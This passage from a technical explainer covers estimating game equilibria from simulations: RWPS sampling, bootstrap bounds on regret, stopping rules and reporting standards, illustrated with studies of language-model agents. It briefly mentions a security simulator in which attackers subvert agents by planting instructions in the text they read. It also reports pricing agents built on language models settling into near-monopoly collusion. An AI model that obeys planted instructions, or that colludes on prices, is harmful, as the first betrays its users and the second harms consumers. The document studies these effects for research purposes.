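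To find out where the advantage came from, the experimenters kept the surrogate and changed only how the method picked cells.

| Rule for picking cells | Hidden qualities | Colonel Blotto |
|---|---|---|
| Full RWPS score | 0.024 | 0.082 |
| Rule of Sokota and co-authors | 0.032 | 0.120 |
| Surrogate's uncertainty alone | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.162 |

Adding the surrogate to random sampling reduced the regret from 0.113 to 0.058 on one game and from 0.293 to 0.162 on the other. In both games, that is 62% of the total improvement over random sampling alone, and choosing the cells by score accounts for the other 38%. The split might have been different if the experimenters had added the score first. The full score's advantage over the rule of Sokota and co-authors was statistically significant only on Blotto.

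The game with hidden qualities suits RWPS unusually well because its payoffs have exactly the form that the row-and-column model assumes. In a smaller test with five seeds, replacing the informative embeddings with random numbers raised the regret of RWPS from 0.045 to 0.060. Minimum-regret-first search, which doesn't use embeddings, had a regret of 0.053 in both cases, so RWPS lost its advantage. Minimum-regret-first search also does better than RWPS at low budgets when the set of strategies is fixed and there are no earlier rounds to learn from.

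#### When progressive sampling catches up

The budget in the main comparison was too small for progressive sampling, whose published schedule starts with 294 samples per cell. A budget of 5% of a 14-by-14 table covers only about ten cells. Lanier and colleagues therefore ran another test on fixed 21-by-21 payoff tables, with budgets large enough to simulate every cell up to 100 times. The table shows the regret of RWPS and of the version of progressive sampling that removes strategies while preserving mixed equilibria.

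| Budget, in full tables | Hidden qualities: RWPS | Hidden qualities: progressive | Blotto: RWPS | Blotto: progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.214 | 0.043 | 0.617 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.404 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Progressive sampling caught up at 100 full tables, the only budget at which this version stopped sampling any payoffs early. It did so for 0.5% of payoffs in the game with hidden qualities and 6.1% in Blotto. The test used only four seeds and an earlier version of RWPS, so the exact crossover point is uncertain. Progressive sampling is also designed to give a guarantee that covers every payoff in the table, which RWPS doesn't provide.

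#### Network security simulators

The remaining tests used simulators of attacks on computer networks. In CyGym, the attacker tries to take over machines and the defender responds with incomplete information. The Agentic Network Security Game replaces the machines with language-model agents, which an attacker can subvert by planting instructions in the text they read. Every method started with most of the payoff table already simulated and could simulate at most 11 more cells in CyGym and 13 more in the agentic game.

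RWPS reached its lowest regret after simulating one new cell in each game, while random sampling without a surrogate and minimum-regret-first search needed most of the available cells to do so. In CyGym, RWPS did about as well when it picked cells at random, so the surrogate accounted for most of its advantage. Without the score, RWPS needed four cells in the agentic game instead of one.

In the agentic game, the neural networks trained on 36 known cells and predicted the other 13 less accurately than a flat average would have, so the experimenters used the row-and-column model throughout. On a third simulator, Cyberwheel, noise was larger than the differences between payoffs, and every method that was able to simulate new cells did about equally well.

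These tables are small enough to simulate in full. The security games had six or seven strategies per player, and the largest artificial games had only 441 cells. The savings would matter most in games with hundreds of strategies per player, but Lanier and colleagues have not tested the method on games that large. In such games, the confirmation set would be a small share of the table only if equilibria still used few strategies.

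## Checking and reporting a finished analysis

A solver returns a profile whose estimated regret is close to zero, but the profile's true regret may be higher. Cassell observed in 2014 that many studies published approximate equilibria without a measure of statistical confidence and rarely released their raw results. Researchers often stopped sampling when a candidate passed an "eye test", meaning the average payoffs showed no profitable deviation and the variances didn't look alarming.

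### Bootstrapping the regret

Standard formulas for confidence intervals work poorly for regret because regret is a maximum, and a maximum is not normally distributed even when each average payoff is. *Bootstrap Statistics for Empirical Games* (Wiedenbeck, Cassell and Wellman, 2014) proposed using the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data already collected to estimate how much a result would vary if the data were collected again.

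1. Fix the profile to be checked, usually the equilibrium of the empirical game.
2. For each cell with m runs, draw m of those runs at random with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the drawn payoffs to make a new table.
4. Calculate the regret of the fixed profile in the new table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and sort the results. The value that 95% of them don't exceed is the 95% level, an approximate upper bound on the true regret.

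Each draw in step 2 should keep all players' payoffs from a run together, because the players faced the same random conditions. If the analyst ran every profile under the same conditions, each draw of conditions should apply to every cell. An analyst who used a surrogate should refit it to each resample. The bootstrap can't fill a cell that has no runs and no prediction, so the analyst needs something like the optimistic certificate for such a cell.

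Resampling works because the resampled averages differ from the observed averages roughly as the observed averages differ from the true payoffs. Suppose the flipped table, in which A beats C, came from 100 matches per pairing. The regret of fielding A against A is zero in about 68% of resampled tables, and its 95th percentile is 0.06. The true regret is 0.02. Hoeffding's intervals for the same matches allow a regret of up to 0.135.

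In the other 32% of resampled tables, A against A is no longer an equilibrium. The analyst therefore can't be confident which strategies the true equilibrium uses, even though playing A probably gives up little payoff.

### Calibration

No theorem guarantees that the true regret will fall below the 95% level 95% of the time, so Wiedenbeck and colleagues tested this experimentally. For each type of artificial game and noise, they generated 1,000 true games, estimated each from 5 to 500 samples per payoff, and solved the estimated games. They also used data from a simulator of credit networks with six players and six strategies. In their tabulated results, which are for 10 and 100 samples per payoff, the true regret was below the 95% level in 92.4% to 99.7% of cases.

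A well-calibrated bound can still be loose. In one set of random games with payoffs between 0 and 100, the 95% level for pure equilibria was 71.6 after 10 samples and 13.5 after 100. Calibration was worse with very few samples or when the noise was much larger than the differences between payoffs. The other percentiles of the bootstrap distribution were also less accurate for the credit networks than for the artificial games. The coverage rates are averages over many games, so the rate for a particular game could be lower.

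### Deciding when to stop

Analysts can also use the bootstrap to decide when to stop sampling. After each batch of samples, the analyst solves the game, bootstraps the regret of every equilibrium found, and stops when at least one has a 95% level below the target. Wiedenbeck and colleagues compared this rule with two common rules of thumb, using a target regret of 0.5, payoffs between 0 and 100, and a cap of 1,000 samples per profile.

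| Game | Stop when | Average samples per profile | Average true regret | True regret within 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, very noisy | equilibria stop changing | 79 | 2.64 | 96% |
| | all standard errors are below 1 | 1,000 | 0.52 | 96% |
| | bootstrap level is below 0.5 | 94 | 0.93 | 90% |
| Credit network | equilibria stop changing | 67 | 0.047 | 98% |
| | all standard errors are below 1 | 116 | 0.039 | 95% |
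| | bootstrap level is below 0.5 | 11 | 0.030 | 99% |

The bootstrap rule saved many samples, but in the noisy games its average regret was almost twice the target. The median regret was close to zero, so most answers were good and a few were very bad. Across all of Cassell's settings, the 95% level covered the true regret in 88% to 99% of cases after this rule stopped. Unlike a time-uniform bound, the rule does not correct for repeated checks.

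A related rule tests a single candidate by sampling only that candidate's confirmation set until a two-sided bootstrap interval lies entirely above or below the target regret. Wiedenbeck and colleagues found that the rule classified at least 92% of candidates correctly in every experiment, but this overall rate can hide serious errors. In one credit-network experiment, 96 of the 1,000 candidates met the target. The rule reached a confident decision on 12 of those 96 and wrongly rejected all 12. Its overall accuracy was still 97.4% because most candidates did not meet the target.

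### Three numbers for one auction

Wellman and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the small auction they had estimated from 20 samples per profile. Each of two bidders could bid a fraction of 0.3 or 0.7. In the estimated equilibrium, each chose 0.3 with probability 0.35. The regret of this mixture was 0.14 in the first resampled table. Over 50 resampled tables, its mean was 0.24, its median 0.16 and its 95th percentile 0.72.

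Bennett's inequality bounds the payoff errors by about 5.63, so any equilibrium of the estimated game has a regret of at most about 11.3 in the true game. This guarantee holds with probability at least 95% if the runs are independent and the range and variance used are correct. It does not show whether this particular equilibrium's regret is well below 11.3.

The bootstrap's 0.72 is about a sixteenth of the guaranteed limit, but it is only an estimate, and only for one profile. It depends on the 20 samples in each cell being representative. With 50 resamples, it also depends on the two or three largest values, so another 50 could give a noticeably different level. Resampling requires no simulator runs, so the analyst could easily draw several thousand resamples.

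The auction was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the true regret, which was only 0.01. A different set of 20 samples per profile could have led to an equilibrium with a higher true regret, so this result doesn't show that 20 samples are usually enough.

### Problems that better sampling can fix

Solving a game and testing the solution on the same samples is a problem because the best of many estimates is usually too high. If 20 equally strong agents each play 100 matches, the highest observed win rate will average about 59%. When the analyst runs the agent with that win rate again, its win rate will probably fall towards 50%, which is a sign of this problem.

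The calibration tests used the same samples to find each equilibrium and to bootstrap its regret, so their results already include some of the effect of reusing samples. But those games had at most six strategies, and the effect can be larger when an analyst searches through hundreds. It is safer to fix the profile and then take fresh samples of its confirmation set.

In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) simulated calls between a phone scammer and an agent that tries to waste the scammer's time. Each side chose one of ten tactics at every turn. For each of three language models, the researchers built a payoff table from 100 calls, computed the table's equilibrium, and measured how close the agent's choices in those same calls came to it. New calls would provide a more independent test of whether the agent had learned to play well.

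**Correlated runs.** The calls contained about 2,900 to 4,200 turns per model, or 29 to 42 for each of the table's 100 cells on average. Turns from the same call are related, so they carry less information than the same number of independent runs. If observations come in groups of k with a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of their average is

1 + (k − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent observations. With 35 turns per call and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 7.8, and 3,500 turns are worth about 450 independent ones. The analyst can detect the problem by resampling whole calls instead of turns and checking whether the interval widens. More calls would reduce the error much more than longer calls would.

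Another problem with this table is that the scammer's payoff at each turn includes the card details obtained at earlier turns. A tactic that scammers tend to use late in successful calls therefore gets credit for what earlier tactics achieved. Collecting more calls wouldn't fix this, but assigning tactics at random would.

Bootstrapping can miss the uncertainty caused by rare, large payoffs. Suppose a strategy earns 100 in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest, so its expected payoff is 1. A sample of 20 runs has an 82% chance of containing only zeros. Every bootstrap average is then zero, so the estimated uncertainty is also zero. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of observing the large payoff at least once.

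If a few runs account for most of a cell's average payoff, or the average jumps after a new batch of runs, the sample is probably too small. A sample that has missed rare, large payoffs shows neither sign. The analyst then needs to know the possible range of payoffs from a source other than the sample, and to use a bound that depends on that range, such as Hoeffding's or Bennett's.

### Problems that more runs cannot fix

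A solver that returns only one equilibrium gives an incomplete forecast when a game has several. For example, two friends want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, the first earns 3 and the second earns 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the first earns 2 and the second earns 3. They earn nothing if they go to different concerts. Both choosing Bach is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Stravinsky. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each friend's expected payoff is 1.2. The first friend's average payoff across the three equilibria is about 2.07, which is not the payoff at any of them.

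The choice of equilibrium can affect a study's main result. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* measures collusion between pricing programs on a scale from 0% for competitive prices to 100% for monopoly prices. In one game, collusion was about 70% at a pure equilibrium and about 50% at the mixed equilibrium with the highest entropy. More runs would make both estimates more accurate but wouldn't show which equilibrium real firms would reach. The analyst should start the solver from many points and report the range of outcomes across the equilibria it finds.

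To check whether a conclusion depends on which strategies were included, an analyst can remove each strategy in turn and solve the game again. This needs no new payoff samples. If the conclusion often changes, it may also change when someone adds a strategy. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* applies a version of this test on a large scale. Two parties choose language models to bargain, trade or persuade for them, and a regulator chooses the market rules that lead to the fairest or most efficient equilibrium. Adding one model to the available set changed the regulator's best choice in 43% to 53% of cases.

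The analyst can also train a new strategy against the reported equilibrium, as in PSRO. If training doesn't find a profitable strategy, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because training may have missed one.

A simulator can differ from the world it models. In Basta and colleagues' study, one language model played both the scammer and the agent and also analysed the dialogue. The researchers chose the payoff formula, which gives the scammer a bonus of 100 for complete card details and 15 for hanging up early. Real scammers may behave differently or have other priorities. An analyst can change such assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds, and compare the simulation with records of real play where they exist.

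Language models can also change or disappear. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* could not reproduce an earlier finding of collusion because the original models were no longer available. With newer models and a similar prompt, it found competitive pricing from most starting points.

### Three studies of language-model agents

Three studies from 2026 illustrate these checks. The number of games per cell for *Sequential LLM Release* is an average, about 80,100 games divided by the number of cells (28 markets with 169 ordered pairs of models each).

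| | Tewolde and colleagues | *Algorithmic Collusion* | *Sequential LLM Release* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | 6 language models | 6 combinations of instructions and past play, all using one model | 13 language models |
| Samples per cell | 3 | 40 | about 17 |
| Uncertainty reported | ± figures for results averaged over four games | 95% intervals for each strategy's average payoff and its loss against the equilibrium mixture | intervals for cells, and 95% intervals for the main percentages |

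#### Cooperation among six models

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation systems help models cooperate in four games. They scaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The average payoff was 0.07 ± 0.02 without any mechanism, 0.80 ± 0.04 with contracts and 0.70 ± 0.08 with mediators. These differences are large enough to conclude that contracts and mediators increased cooperation among these models in these games.

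The data are much weaker evidence of which model is best. Under repeated play, the six models averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, with ± figures between 0.12 and 0.18. The researchers acknowledge that three repetitions may not give significant results for a single combination of models, so they rely on aggregates. Bootstrapping single cells wouldn't help much. If a pairing cooperates 80% of the time, all three runs have the same outcome in 52% of samples, and resampling those runs shows no variation.

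The simulation of an evolving population depends more on individual cells of the payoff table, because a few successful models can take over. Its finding that cooperation rose is more convincing because it held under contracts, mediators and repeated play. The data provide weaker support for claims about which models survive in a particular game.

#### Collusion between pricing agents

In the language-model part of *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, two agents chose among four price levels for 50 rounds. Two of the six strategies each formed a pure equilibrium when both agents used it. A mixed equilibrium put weights of 0.44 and 0.56 on these two strategies. Against this mixture, each of the other four strategies earned between 0.047 and 0.059 less than the two in it, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.01. Forty runs per cell were therefore enough to show that these four were worse replies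 to the estimated mixture.

The exact weights are less certain because the two equilibrium strategies earned similar payoffs against themselves and each other. This uncertainty has little effect on the main conclusion, since all of these match-ups led to prices close to full collusion.

The researchers selected six of 24 candidate strategies to represent different kinds of behaviour, so they limit their conclusion to "the selected strategy set". The data support the claim that collusion can be an equilibrium among these six. The data can't establish how often pricing agents would collude in a real market, or whether one of the other 18 candidates could profit by undercutting the colluding agents.

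#### Releases that change the rules

*Sequential LLM Release* finds that a new model can change the regulator's choice, helping one party and harming the other, even if nobody uses the model in the final equilibrium. This effect accounted for up to about 30% of the cases in which a release moved the two parties' payoffs in opposite directions.

The reported 95% intervals for the main percentages are narrower than two percentage points. They are based on a sample size of 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each regulatory goal. But these comparisons all use subsets of the same 13 models and reuse the same payoff estimates. The estimated payoffs of any two different models against each other enter 2,048 of the 8,178 subsets. One inaccurate cell in a payoff table can therefore affect thousands of comparisons, and the intervals don't account for this. A better check would resample the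 games in every cell, rebuild all the tables and recalculate the percentages.

Small differences can decide the regulator's choice. In the study's bargaining example, releasing a new model would lower fairness to 0.976 under the old rules, so the regulator switches to rules that give 0.990. With about 20 games per cell, an analyst could reliably distinguish these two values only if the standard deviation of fairness across games were below about 0.02.

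The study shows that the effect occurs in payoff tables estimated from the behaviour of language models. The exact percentages are much less certain than the intervals suggest. The researchers describe their results as controlled evidence and don't claim to measure how often the effect occurs in deployed markets.

### What a report should contain

- The strategies, how the analyst selected them, and which candidates were left out. For language models, this includes exact versions, prompts and settings.
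- The simulator's main assumptions, the definition of the payoffs and their possible range.
- The number of independent runs in each cell, any runs that shared random conditions, and the rule for stopping.
- The payoff table with standard errors, clear marks on predicted or empty cells, and the raw results.
- Every equilibrium found, the solver used, and the reason for highlighting one equilibrium. A ranking needs ranking intervals.
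- An upper bound on the regret of the reported profile, the method used to calculate it, and whether it came from fresh samples.
- How the conclusions change when the analyst removes a strategy, chooses another equilibrium or changes an assumption in the simulator.
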